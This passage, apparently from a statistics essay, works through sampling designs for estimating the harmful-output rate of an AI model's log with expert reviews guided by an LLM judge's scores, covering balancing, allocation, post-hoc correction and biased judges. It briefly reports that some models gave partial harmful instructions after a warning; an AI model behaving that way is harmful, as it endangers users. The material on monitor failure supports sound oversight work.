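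| Optimal probabilities, balanced on the flag | 289 | 1.29 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.113 | 7,200 |

Allocation reduces the variance more than balancing does. Changing the inclusion probabilities cuts the variance by 70% without any balancing, and balancing then removes a further 12%. Balancing looks more useful if it comes first, because it removes 42% when the probabilities are equal. But for a team that can choose its probabilities, the relevant comparison is between the two designs that use the optimal ones, and their standard errors differ by less than 0.01 points.

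To see why the gain shrinks, compare the two formulas. For independent draws, Skalnes and Oberst give the variance as

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1-\pi_k}{\pi_k}\,y_k^2 ,$$

which is the formula for balanced samples with the label in place of the residual. In a group where a share $p$ of the outputs is harmful, the squared labels average $p$ and the squared residuals average $p(1-p)$. Balancing on the group therefore removes a share $p$ of its contribution to the variance. That share is 53% for the flagged outputs, but only 0.2% for the unflagged ones.

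When the sample is balanced on the flag, switching from equal to optimal probabilities cuts the flagged outputs' share of the variance from 65% to 12%. The other 88% comes from the unflagged outputs, which include 200 harmful ones that the judge missed. The 1,711 reviews of unflagged outputs find 3.5 of these on average, but finding two or five would be quite ordinary, and each one found adds almost 0.06 percentage points to the estimated rate. Balancing on the flag can't prevent this variation, because it treats all 98,500 unflagged outputs as identical.

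Balancing does prevent variation in the number of flagged outputs. In independent draws, that number typically differs from its average of 289 by about 15, which moves the estimated rate by about 0.04 points. Because the squares of the errors add, this raises the total error only from 0.113 to 0.121 points. By Skalnes and Oberst's formula, fixing the sample size at 2,000 without controlling the number of flagged outputs would achieve about a fifth of the improvement from balancing.

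Unequal allocation doesn't always help this much. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, letting the sampling rate differ between two groups saves at most 12.9% of the human reviews, even when the judge explains 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in the other. Those calculations assume that human ratings vary equally in both groups, but in a log with rare harm, the variance of the labels is more than 120 times as high among the flagged outputs as among the rest.

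Combining the two techniques is also established practice outside AI. *Scalable and Efficient Multiple Imputation for Case-Cohort Studies via Influence Function-Based Supersampling* (2025) concerns medical studies in which a measurement is too expensive to take on every participant. It calculates optimal inclusion probabilities, then draws a balanced sample with the cube method.

### When the standard deviations are guesses

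To calculate the optimal number of flagged reviews, 289, the team would have to know how many harmful outputs each group contains, which is roughly what the audit is supposed to find out. But a rough guess is enough to get most of the gain, because the variance changes little near the optimum. The variance is 2% above the minimum if the team reads 200 flagged outputs and 1,800 others, and 6% above if it reads 500 and 1,500.

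Large errors in the judge's scores raise the variance more, especially if the judge is too confident that outputs are harmless. (A separate section covers the effects of a biased judge.) An output with a score of exactly zero would have no chance of review, which would make the estimator biased. *Balanced Active Inference* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids very small probabilities by averaging the uncertainty-based inclusion probability with the equal-probability value, giving each half the weight by default. In the running example, this sends about 159 reviews to flagged outputs and raises the variance by only 6%.

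A pilot sample can replace guesses with data, but small pilots don't work well when harm is rare. Choi and colleagues label ten outputs from each group and estimate the harmful share (in their case, the share of correct answers) after adding half a success and half a failure, so that no group's estimated standard deviation is zero. In the running example, a pilot of ten unflagged outputs would contain no harmful ones 98% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be 0.21 instead of the true 0.045, and reviewers would check only about 80 flagged outputs. The variance would be 30% above the minimum, though still well below the variance from sampling with equal probabilities and balancing on the flag.

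*TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the allocation as labels arrive and keeps sampling from groups whose variance is still uncertain. This is hard to combine with a single balanced draw, because the cube method needs every inclusion probability before it starts. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) avoids the need for early labels. It has another model answer each test question several times and uses the agreement among the answers in place of the unknown standard deviations. A safety team could try the same with repeated runs of its judge, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time would look certain.

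### When the score and the label aren't linearly related

Balancing on a score removes only the variance in the label that a linear function of the score can predict. If the share of harmful outputs rises slowly over most of the scale and steeply near the top, a straight line fits badly. Suppose the judge in the running example gives three possible scores, with 1 corresponding to a flag.

| Judge score | Outputs | Harmful | Harmful share |
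|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88,500 | 50 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1,500 | 800 | 53% |

A straight line in the score explains only 19% of the variance in the labels, less than half of what the flag explains. The line rises by the same amount from 0 to 0.5 as from 0.5 to 1, but almost all of the increase in the harmful share comes in the upper half. With equal inclusion probabilities, balancing on this more detailed score would therefore give a less precise estimate than balancing on the flag.

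Balancing on the three score levels separately fixes this. The team gives each level its own yes/no variable, so the prediction for each level is its harmful share, and $R^2$ rises to 42%. Balancing on the sample size, the score and the square of the score gives the same result here, because a parabola can pass through any three points. With a continuous score, the team can approximate a curve with score ranges or a few powers of the score. Robertson, Price and colleagues (2026) note in *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* that category indicators, transformations and interactions can all serve this purpose.

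The example also shows that a judge that ranks the less suspicious outputs well is valuable mainly for allocation, because its scores show where to look for missed harm. The 10,000 outputs with a score of 0.5 contain 150 of the 200 harmful outputs that the flag misses. With equal probabilities, balancing on this score only reduces the standard error from 0.168 points for the flag alone to 0.167. But if the team also recalculates the optimal probabilities, the experts read about 368 outputs with a score of 1, 598 with a score of 0.5 and 1,034 with a score of 0. The standard error then falls from 0.113 to 0.088 points, and the variance falls by 40%.

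Teams that don't know the shape of the curve can instead spread the sample across the scores. The local pivotal method does this by taking two outputs with similar scores and raising one's chance of selection while lowering the other's. The sample then covers the whole range of scores evenly, much as it would with narrow score ranges. Jauslin, Panahbehagh and Tillé explain in *Sequential Spatially Balanced Sampling* (2022) that samples spread in this way stay balanced even if the quantity of interest depends non-linearly on the auxiliary variables.

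Robertson and colleagues go further by trying to match the full distribution of the auxiliary variables. They tested this on 155 soil locations near the river Meuse, drawing samples of 20 to estimate metal totals. The typical error was 10–17% lower than with the better of two existing spreading methods. They also prove an upper limit on the variance, but the proof requires outputs with identical scores to have identical values of $y_k/\pi_k$. Harmful and harmless outputs often share a score, so the limit doesn't apply to an audit. Spreading can remove the error from a badly fitting curve, but not the variation among outputs with the same score.

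### Why adding variables stops helping

After the first two or three balancing variables, adding more, such as finer score ranges, scores from several judges, or the language and length of each output, cannot lower $R^2$ but usually raises it by less and less. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) splits several sets of human-labelled model outputs into ten score ranges, separately for each task group where the data had them. After that, the best linear use of the score differences within each range could reduce the mean squared error by only another 1–5% in its main comparisons.

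Each extra variable makes the others harder to balance, since the flight phase can leave as many outputs undecided as there are variables. Robertson and colleagues measured this effect with samples of 50 from simulated populations of 1,000. For a variant of the cube method that also spreads the sample, the imbalance rose from 15% of a simple random sample's with two variables to 26% with twenty. The overall mismatch between the sample's distribution and the population's grew faster, from 12% of a simple random sample's to 50%.

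An audit of 2,000 outputs can balance on more variables than that. Davezies and colleagues show that, for variables with fixed bounds, the imbalance becomes negligible in large samples as long as the number of variables grows more slowly than the square root of the sample size, which is about 45 here. This result sets no exact limit, but it suggests that balancing on ten score ranges is safe and that balancing on a hundred may not be. Very narrow ranges also have the same rounding problem as rare flags.

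Tillé advises choosing a few variables that are closely related to the quantity of interest and not too closely related to one another. He adds that each additional variable makes it harder to estimate the variance reliably from the sample. Two judges built on similar models would probably give similar scores, so balancing on both would add a constraint but very little information.

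## Balancing the sample or correcting the estimate afterwards

Balancing uses the judge's scores to choose which outputs the experts read. A team could instead draw a simple random sample, have the experts label it, and then use the scores to adjust the estimate. The adjustment takes a few lines of arithmetic and no special sampling software, so the cube method is worth using only if it achieves something the adjustment can't.

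### How correction works

The simplest correction is the difference estimator:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{diff}}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}s_k+\frac1N\sum_{k\in S}\frac{y_k-s_k}{\pi_k}.$$

The first term is the average judge score over the whole log. The second is the weighted average of label minus score in the audit sample, which estimates how far off the judge is on average. Their sum is unbiased even if the judge's scores are very inaccurate.

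In the running example, with the flag as the score, the first term is 1.5%. The 700 false flags each contribute −1 to the judge's total error and the 200 misses each contribute +1, so the second term averages −0.5%. The standard error with 2,000 reviews is 0.210 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.220 of an uncorrected random audit. The correction helps so little because the estimator counts every flagged output as harmful, when only 53% of them are. If only 100 outputs in the log were harmful and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the correction would raise the standard error from 0.07 to 0.19 points.

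The regression estimator avoids this by giving the scores a weight $\lambda$. With equal inclusion probabilities it is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{reg}}=\bar y_S+\lambda\,(\bar s-\bar s_S),$$

where $\bar y_S$ and $\bar s_S$ are the sample averages of the labels and scores, and $\bar s$ is the average score in the log. The best $\lambda$ is the slope of a regression of the labels on the scores, here 0.53. Suppose the sample happens to contain 40 flagged outputs instead of 30. The uncorrected estimate is then about 1.27% on average. Flagged outputs make up 2.0% of the sample but 1.5% of the log, so the correction subtracts 0.53 × 0.5 points and the estimate comes back to 1.00%.

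Calibration corrects the estimate by adjusting the weights, keeping them close to the original ones while making the sample's weighted totals match the log's. With 40 flagged outputs in the sample, each flagged output's weight falls from 50 to 37.5 and each unflagged output's weight rises to about 50.3. When calibration uses a single yes/no flag, it gives exactly the regression estimate and is called post-stratification.

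Machine learning researchers know these estimators as prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the original version is algebraically identical to a difference estimator from 1976. PPI++, the later version with a tuned weight, is the regression estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) likewise equates tuning the weight on a task's own labels with a regression estimator. Unlike the older tradition, PPI usually treats the log as a sample from a wider population, which adds uncertainty about the average score. That uncertainty disappears when the target is the rate in one fully scored log.

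### Why the two gains don't add up

Write the label as $a+b\,s_k+e_k$, as before, and let $\hat b$ be the slope that the team fits to its sample. The error of the corrected estimate is then

$$\hat\theta_{\text{reg}}-\theta=(b-\hat b)\,(\bar s_S-\bar s)+(\bar e_S-\bar e).$$

In a large sample, both factors of the first term are small, so their product is negligible and the error comes almost entirely from the residuals. Balancing sets $\bar s_S-\bar s$ to zero, which removes the first term and leaves the same residuals. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that a tuned correction multiplies the number of labels needed by about $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between labels and predictions. This is the same as the factor $1-R^2$ from balancing on one score.

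Balancing the sample and correcting the estimate therefore remove the same part of the variance. If the sample is exactly balanced on the score, the regression estimator's correction is zero for any $\lambda$, so both it and the difference estimator return the plain Horvitz-Thompson estimate.

Davezies and colleagues prove that if the outcomes in their experiments depend linearly on the balancing variables, the plain estimator reaches the best large-sample precision that any standard estimator could achieve with those variables. Their simulations suggest that this also holds without linearity, but they have not proved it.

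Balancing the sample and correcting the estimate afterwards also overlap when inclusion probabilities are unequal. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a survey-weighted form of prediction-powered inference. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) combine several predictors and decide separately for each case whether to collect a label. For a fixed log, their variance formula reduces to the sum of squared residuals, each multiplied by $(1-\pi_k)/\pi_k$, which is also the formula for a balanced sample. In the running example, independent draws with optimal probabilities had a variance of 1.47 × 10⁻⁶, and balancing lowered it to 1.29 × 10⁻⁶. Correcting the estimate from the independent draws lowers it to practically the same figure.

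Allocation is different, because correcting the estimate afterwards can't change how many reviews each group received. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) study stratified sampling followed by a correction that uses language-model scores. Stratifying still improves precision if the model's errors are larger, more biased or more variable in some groups than in others, and the best allocation follows a rule like Neyman's.

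### Small samples

With few labels, the product $(b-\hat b)(\bar s_S-\bar s)$ is no longer negligible. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for the running example, assuming equal inclusion probabilities.

| Method | 2,000 reviews | 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no correction | 0.220 | 0.703 |
| Random sample, difference estimator with the raw flag | 0.210 | 0.669 |
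| Random sample, regression estimator with a fitted weight | 0.169 | 0.584 |
| Sample balanced on the flag, no correction | 0.168 | 0.535 |

With 2,000 reviews, fitting the weight adds about 2% to the variance. With 200 it adds 19%, because the sample contains three flagged outputs on average and a weight that depends on three labels is very noisy. The 19% excludes the 5% of random samples with no flagged outputs, where the team can't fit a weight. Balancing avoids this problem because every balanced sample contains exactly three flagged outputs.

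Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, work out when a fitted correction makes an estimate worse. For normally distributed data, PPI++ gives a better estimate than the labels alone only if the correlation between predictions and labels is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. For 200 labels that threshold is 0.07, and the flag's correlation of 0.65 is well above it. But rare yes/no labels are far from normally distributed, and the number of flagged outputs in the sample is a better guide to the quality of the fit than the number of reviews.

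A team with earlier audits can use them to set $\lambda$ in advance instead of fitting it. The estimate is then exactly unbiased, and $\lambda$ only has to be roughly right. In this example, any value from 0.4 to 0.65 keeps the variance within 5% of the minimum. This seems to me a serious alternative to the cube method for a team that audits every month with the same judge, provided the judge and the traffic don't change much.

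Balancing has two other advantages when samples are small. It keeps the weights fixed, whereas calibrated weights depend on which outputs are drawn. Tillé notes that the usual variance formula for the regression estimator ignores this randomness, so it tends to be too low. Balancing also rules out the most lopsided samples. Correcting the estimate afterwards can only reweight the reviews that the experts did. If a language accounts for 500 of the 100,000 outputs, a balanced sample can guarantee ten reviews in that language, while a simple random sample could easily contain six or fourteen.

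### Where correction does better

Correction needs only the log's totals and the values for the sampled outputs, which is less information than balancing needs. This matters little for judge scores, since the team has to score the whole log to get the total score. It matters more for a variable like user country, if a privacy rule lets the team see only overall counts for the log. Because correction happens after the draw, a team that later gets a better judge can also rescore the log and use the new scores.

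The same judge must score the sample and the rest of the log. Mozer warns that providers often update language models without notice, and the errors measured on the sample may then not apply to the rest of the log. Using one correction for two groups can also bias comparisons between them. Suppose the judge overstates the harmful-output rate by 0.5 percentage points for an old model and by 0.2 points for its replacement. If the team estimates one average correction from both models' labels and applies it to each, the estimated difference between the models will be wrong by 0.3 points, however many labels the team collects. Estimating a separate correction for each model solves this.

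Correction also has no rounding problem, because weights can take any value. Tillé therefore finds calibration more efficient when the scores predict the labels almost perfectly. If every score equals its label, the difference estimator is exactly right for any sample, but a balanced sample may still miss the target slightly. With 2,000 reviews and a numeric score, the miss is at most 0.05 percentage points. That hardly matters next to the flag's residual error of 0.168 points, but it could matter for a judge with an $R^2$ of 99%, whose residual error would be 0.022 points.

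### Using both

Tillé advises balancing the sample and then calibrating its weights. Balanced sampling removes most of the imbalance, so calibration changes the weights only slightly. Calibration removes the imbalance left by rounding, and it can also use variables that were not available when the sample was drawn.

The calibration should include the balancing variables again, even if the team has better ones by then. Suppose a team balances on the flag and later calibrates only on output length. If the sample contains too many long outputs, calibration lowers their weights. If flagged outputs tend to be long, their weighted total then drops below 1,500, and the imbalance that the draw removed comes back. Tillé allows an exception when the old variables don't help predict the labels once the new ones are known, as when the new ones are more recent measurements of the same thing. Scores from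 an improved version of the same judge might qualify.

### Evidence from survey experiments

Tian, Ren and Ma (2026), in *Balancing Covariates in Survey Experiments*, measured how much balancing helps when the estimate is also adjusted by regression. A survey experiment draws a sample from a population and randomly assigns part of it to a treatment. Their design stratifies the population, balances the sample by rejective sampling instead of the cube method, and then redraws the treatment assignment until the treated and untreated groups are similar.

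They extended Fuller's large-sample result to this design, showing that balancing doesn't change the variance of the adjusted estimate if the adjustment includes every variable used for balancing. They then ran several simulations 1,000 times each. Three used artificial populations of 8,000 to 40,000. Others used 49,452 respondents to a 2014 US election survey and filled in the unobserved outcomes with a linear model. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated treatment effect. For the election data, it shows results from the first of three versions.

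| Simulation | Sample size | Unadjusted, strata only | Unadjusted, balanced at both stages | Adjusted, strata only | Adjusted, balanced at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 small strata | 4,000 | 0.137 | 0.096 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 20 small strata, 2 large | 800 | 0.137 | 0.111 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| 2 large strata | 800 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| Election survey | 1,000 | 0.00522 | 0.00312 | 0.00261 | 0.00259 |
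| 4 small strata | 80 | – | – | 0.350 | 0.291 |

Before adjustment, balancing lowered the standard deviation by 12% to 40%. After adjustment, balancing made no visible difference in samples of 800 or more. Adjustment alone did better than balancing alone, partly because it used more variables.

With a sample of 80, balancing still lowered the standard deviation of the adjusted estimate by 17%. When Tian and colleagues repeated that simulation with the ideal coefficients instead of fitted ones, the standard deviation was 0.203 without balancing and 0.201 with it. So nearly all of the benefit came from reducing the effect of errors in the fitted coefficients, as the product term in the error formula predicts.

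An audit has no treatment to assign, so only the balancing of the sample applies. Balancing the sample alone lowered the standard deviation of the unadjusted estimate by 24% in the election data but by only 2% in the simulation with 22 strata. The result for 80 people combines the effects of sample selection and treatment assignment, so it doesn't show how much a small audit would gain from balancing the sample.

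Correcting the estimate afterwards can replace balancing only for the variables included in the correction. In the election data, the adjustment did not include race, so dropping the race-based strata raised the adjusted standard deviation from 0.0026 to 0.0035.

### When score ranges are not enough

With a single judge, a team can usually balance the sample by drawing a fixed number of outputs from each of several score ranges. As with languages and products, the cube method becomes useful when there are many groups. Four judges with five score ranges each make 625 cells, or about three reviews per cell. Davezies and colleagues prove that stratification's balance deteriorates quickly once the number of variables is comparable to the logarithm of the number of units, which is less than 8 for 2,000 units. With more variables than that, stratifying can be worse than not stratifying. In their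 simulations with 500 people and up to 30 variables, only one of which affected the outcome, the cube method could balance on all 30 without losing precision, while the other methods lost some.

Harm categories cause a different problem because they overlap. One output can be both harassment and sexual content, but each output can belong to only one stratum. A separate stratum for every combination of 19 yes/no categories would mean 524,288 strata, more than five times the number of outputs in the log. The cube method can instead balance on the 19 category totals, as long as the flags are not too rare. It can balance on numeric scores at the same time, without cut-offs, and it allows a different inclusion probability for every output.

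A regression correction can use the same mixture of variables. Brawand and colleagues report that using several predictors instead of one made confidence intervals 10–40% narrower on synthetic data and three healthcare tasks, at budgets where the choice between predictors mattered. But a correction must estimate a coefficient for every variable from the labels, and 2,000 reviews of outputs sampled with equal probability include only about 20 harmful ones. The cube method needs no labels to balance on those variables, so its advantage over correction is greatest when a team has many useful scores but few harmful outputs for estimating their coefficients.

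## What happens when the judge is biased

A biased judge does not bias the estimated harmful-output rate if the audit sample is properly drawn. But it often makes the estimate less precise than it could be, and in bad cases less precise than if the audit had ignored the judge.

A biased judge doesn't bias the estimated rate of harmful outputs, because the Horvitz-Thompson estimator uses only the experts' labels and the inclusion probabilities. Even if the team calculated those probabilities from badly wrong scores, it still knows what they are. The estimate would be right on average even if the scores were random numbers. Official registers often contain errors, and Tillé points out that the estimator stays unbiased even when balancing variables taken from them are wrong. The gain in precision depends only on the correlation between those variables and the quantity of interest.

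He adds that errors in the balancing variables rarely affect this correlation. That is plausible for a register of firms, where a few wrong employee counts don't matter much, but less plausible for an automated judge, because its score is an estimate of the label itself and every mistake weakens the correlation.

### Errors that balancing can absorb

Suppose a judge scores every output 0.1 too high. With a fixed sample size and equal inclusion probabilities, the average score rises by 0.1 in both the sample and the log, so a sample balanced on the inflated scores is also balanced on the correct ones. The same is true if the judge halves every score or reverses the scale so that 1 means harmless.

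With unequal probabilities, the team has to balance on a constant as well. If the judge reports $s'_k = c + d\,s_k$ instead of $s_k$, the imbalance in the reported scores is

$$\sum_{k\in S}\frac{s'_k}{\pi_k}-\sum_{k=1}^{N}s'_k \;=\; c\left(\sum_{k\in S}\frac{1}{\pi_k}-N\right)+d\left(\sum_{k\in S}\frac{s_k}{\pi_k}-\sum_{k=1}^{N}s_k\right).$$

Balancing on $s'_k$ alone makes the two terms cancel, but neither has to be zero. If the sample is also balanced on the constant, the first bracket is zero, so the second must be zero too.

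Allocation is more sensitive to bias, because the rule that makes $\pi_k$ proportional to $\sqrt{s_k(1-s_k)}$ uses the level of the scores. The loss of precision can still be small. In the running example, if the judge's scores were all ten times too low, 387 reviews would go to flagged outputs instead of 289, which would raise the variance by 2%.

A judge can also distort the scale unevenly, for instance by giving 0.9 to anything mildly suspicious. This lowers $R^2$, but using score ranges can correct for the distortion, especially if the team defines them by rank, such as the top 1.5% of scores and the next 10%. Each range then contains the same outputs as long as the distortion doesn't change their order. With a fixed cut-off such as 0.5, a shift in the scores can move outputs from one range to another. Ranks don't help if the judge gives mild and severe cases exactly the same score, because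 their order is lost.

### Missed harms

When the judge gives a harmful output the same score as thousands of harmless ones, no transformation of the score can separate them. Even with balancing, chance therefore determines how many of the harmful outputs the judge missed end up in the sample.

False flags increase the variance less than misses do, at least when the team can choose its inclusion probabilities. Suppose the judge in the running example raised another 1,500 false flags, so that it flagged 3,000 outputs and still caught 800 harmful ones. With equal probabilities, balancing would remove 21% of the variance instead of 42%. With the best allocation, the variance would still be 68% below that of a simple random audit, compared with nearly three quarters below for the original judge. If the judge instead kept to 1,500 flags but caught only 400 harmful outputs, the reductions would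 be 10% with equal probabilities and 30% with the best allocation. In both cases 27% of the flags are correct, but the first judge misses 200 harmful outputs and the second misses 600.

Survey statisticians found the same asymmetry when they used cheap questionnaires to look for people with rare conditions. In *Sampling Rare Populations*, Kalton and Anderson (1986) considered a condition that affects 5% of people and calculated how much the best allocation reduces the variance compared with sampling every group at the same rate. If half the people in a high-risk group have the condition, but the group contains only half of all cases, the reduction is 15%. If only 40% of the group have it, but the group contains 80% of all cases, the reduction is 39%. Oversampling a group is therefore worthwhile only if cases are highly concentrated in it and it contains most of them.

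They also cite a rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming that a first-stage screen is economical only if the share of cases among the people it rules out is less than a quarter of the share in the whole population. In the running example, that threshold is 0.25%. The original judge passes narrowly, with 0.20% of its unflagged outputs harmful, and the judge that catches only 400 harmful outputs fails, with 0.61%. Deming also advised that a full examination should cost at least six times as much as the screening, and preferably 40 times or more. His advice is meant for planners deciding whether to pay for screening. In an audit, the judge has already scored the whole log, so a judge that fails the rule can still be useful. With the best allocation, the judge that catches only 400 reduces the variance by 30%.

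One remedy is to loosen the first-stage criterion. Kalton and Anderson describe a survey of deafness in children that used a lower threshold for hearing loss in the home test than in the laboratory test that followed. A team can lower the judge's threshold in the same way, though this produces more false flags. The lower threshold catches harms the judge scored as borderline, but still misses those it scored as plainly harmless.

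### Errors that differ between groups

A judge's mistakes may also be concentrated in one language or topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that several judges gave fairly similar safety ratings to responses about violence, but one of them, Haiku, rated most responses unsafe in a category that included advice in regulated fields. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise in which government AI institutes compared a judge with human annotators in ten languages. In several of those languages, including Malay and Telugu, models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. The institutes concluded that subtle or mixed cases still need human oversight.

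If a judge scores a whole topic too high by the same amount, the team can cancel the shift by balancing on a yes/no indicator for that topic, just as balancing on a constant cancels a shift across all topics. If the score also rises at a different rate within the topic, the team also needs to balance on a group-by-score term, which equals the score inside the topic and zero elsewhere.

These terms matter most to a team that wants a separate rate for each group. Suppose the log in the running example covers two languages, each with a true rate of 1%.

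| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged | 1,200 | 300 |
| Harmful and flagged | 720 | 80 |
| Harmful but not flagged | 80 | 120 |

With equal probabilities, balancing on the overall flag removes 43% of the variance of the English rate, but only 2% for the second language. It fixes the number of flagged outputs in the sample at 30, but not the number in each language. If the team also balances on language and on flags within each language, the sample always contains 24 flagged English outputs and 6 flagged outputs in the second language, and the reductions rise to 54% for English and 11% for the second language. The reduction for the second language remains low because the judge misses 120 of the 200 harmful outputs in that language, and the added balancing variables can't identify them.

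With many groups, matching every total may leave too many rounding problems. Tillé describes a procedure by Chauvet that runs the flight phase separately in each group, pools the undecided outputs, and runs it again on the pool. This keeps every group roughly balanced and prevents the rounding errors from adding up.

The estimated rate for the second language is noisy but unbiased. A team that used the judge's verdicts in place of human labels would have a worse problem, because the judge's errors could bias its estimates. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, warn that even modest differences in error rates between groups can seriously distort a comparison of the groups, and that overall accuracy may not reveal those differences.

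### The running example with a weaker judge

The biased judge flags 1,500 outputs but catches only 400 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Before the experts start reading, the team can't tell it from the original judge by the number of flags. The table gives the standard error of the estimated rate, in percentage points, for 2,000 reviews. Every design except the first is balanced on the flag.

| Design | Flagged outputs read | Original judge (catches 800) | Weaker judge (catches 400) |
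|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 30 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Equal probabilities | 30 | 0.168 | 0.209 |
| Best allocation for the weaker judge | 159 | 0.117 | 0.184 |
| Best allocation for the original judge | 289 | 0.113 | 0.187 |
| Half the budget on flagged outputs | 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.241 |
| All flagged outputs | 1,500 | 0.198 | 0.342 |

The weaker judge explains only 10% of the variance in the labels, so balancing on its scores with equal selection probabilities improves precision little, but it does no harm. Drawing half the sample from flagged outputs is riskier. Compared with simple random sampling, it lowers the variance of the estimated harmful-output rate by 59% with the original judge but raises it by 20% with the weaker one.

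The increase comes from the unflagged outputs. The team now reads only 1,000 of them, so each one it reads has a weight of 98.5 instead of 50. On average, the team finds six of the 600 missed harms, but finding four or eight would also be ordinary, and each one found adds about 0.1 percentage points to the estimate.

The balancing constraint does not cause the loss of precision. If the team kept the same inclusion probabilities but drew each output independently, the variance would be slightly higher, at 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 5.83 × 10⁻⁶. In general, balancing on a useless score does not increase the variance, apart from a little noise from the landing phase, because the best linear prediction can give that score a coefficient of zero. Allocating reviews by such a score can increase the variance, because every extra review of a flagged output leaves one fewer for other outputs.

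The optimal allocation tolerates a weaker judge better than the half-and-half split does. A team that wrongly believed it had the original judge would read 289 flagged outputs. This would give close to the best precision possible with the weaker judge, although the standard error would be 0.187 points instead of the 0.113 the team expected. The design becomes less precise than simple random sampling only when the team reads about 800 or more flagged outputs.

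Overconfident scores could make the audit less precise than a simple random one. Suppose the weaker judge scores its flagged outputs at 0.5 and all the others at 0.00001, when about one in 164 of the others is actually harmful. The usual formula would then assign 1,413 of the 2,000 reviews to flagged outputs, and the estimated harmful-output rate would have twice the variance of an estimate from a simple random audit.

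### When the estimate itself becomes biased

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is unbiased only if every output has a known, nonzero chance of review and the judge does not affect the experts' labels.

The most tempting option is to skip low-scoring outputs. Survey statisticians call this cut-off sampling, and *Small area estimation methods under cut-off sampling* notes that business surveys often use it to leave out small firms, as Statistics Canada's monthly manufacturing survey does. Medical surveys do something similar when doctors examine everyone a questionnaire flags and nobody else. Kalton and Anderson advise caution, because even a low rate of cases in a large unexamined group can add up to a sizeable part of the total. Reading only the flagged outputs gave a rate of 0.8% with the original judge and would give 0.4% with the weaker one. Neither estimate has any sampling error, so there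 is no warning that harmful outputs were missed.

Haziza, Chauvet and Deville (2008) discuss using balanced sampling or calibration to reduce this bias. Both approaches require the excluded outputs to follow the same pattern as the included ones, which is doubtful for judge scores. In the earlier example with three possible scores, the harmful share was 53% at a score of 1 and 1.5% at 0.5. A straight line through those two points predicts minus 50% at a score of 0, where the true share was 0.06%.

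Using totals from the wrong source can also cause bias. Tillé's reassurance about false balancing variables applies only if the totals come from the same register as the individual values. The cube method meets this condition because it takes its targets from the list it samples, but a team can break it when correcting the estimate afterwards. Suppose the provider updates the judge, and the new version flags 2.0% of the log instead of 1.5%. If the team uses the new total but keeps the old flags for the sampled outputs, the regression correction adds 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.27 percentage points, to the estimated rate. This bias is larger than the standard error of 0.168 points, and reading more outputs won't reduce it. Using last month's total for this month's log causes the same problem. A team can prevent it by saving one set of scores for the whole log and using it for both the sample and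 the totals.

A hand-picked sample can match the population on every controlled total and still misrepresent it on other variables. Gini and Galvani's sample of census districts did so on most of the variables they hadn't controlled. Suppose a team picks 30 flagged and 1,970 unflagged outputs but prefers short ones because they are quicker to read. If short outputs are less often harmful, the experts might find harm in 40% of the flagged outputs instead of 53%, and in 0.1% of the unflagged ones instead of 0.2%. The sample is balanced on the flag, but the estimated rate is 0.70% instead of 1%.

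The last source of bias is the reviewers, if they can see the judge's verdict. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label the themes of quotes from community conversations, some unaided and others with labels suggested by a language model. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87% when the crowdworkers saw GPT-4's suggestions.

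The suggestions also changed the estimated prevalence of some themes. In one set of 200 quotes, the majority vote of unaided annotators identified four people who based their vaccine decisions on data. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority vote identified 19. GPT-4's measured accuracy also rose, although its labels hadn't changed. Its average F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, went from 0.47 to 0.79.

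These participants were crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues say specialists might be less suggestible. But a more objective task doesn't remove the effect. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had assigned to tables of emissions data. Those who viewed AI favorably left more of its mistakes uncorrected, while those who viewed it negatively more often changed correct labels. Having a second AI do the checking wouldn't be safe either if it sees the first one's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict, even when that judge could inspect the evidence itself.

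In an audit, such influence would bias the rate and conceal the bias. Suppose experts who see the judge's flags accept 30% of the false ones and overlook 30% of the harms that the judge missed. The log would then appear to contain 1,150 harmful outputs instead of 1,000. The flag would also appear to explain 59% of the variance in the labels instead of 42%, so the balanced audit would report a standard error of 0.152 points instead of 0.168, even though its estimate would be less accurate.

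The safeguard is to hide the judge's scores and shuffle the outputs, so that experts can't guess the judge's verdict from the order. This probably adds little time, since annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment were no faster with suggestions than without them.

### Floors on the inclusion probabilities

Blind review doesn't help with harms that the judge scores as harmless. For those, the team needs to keep every inclusion probability well above zero. The simplest way is to average the judge-based probabilities with equal ones, as before, but with an adjustable weight $\tau$:

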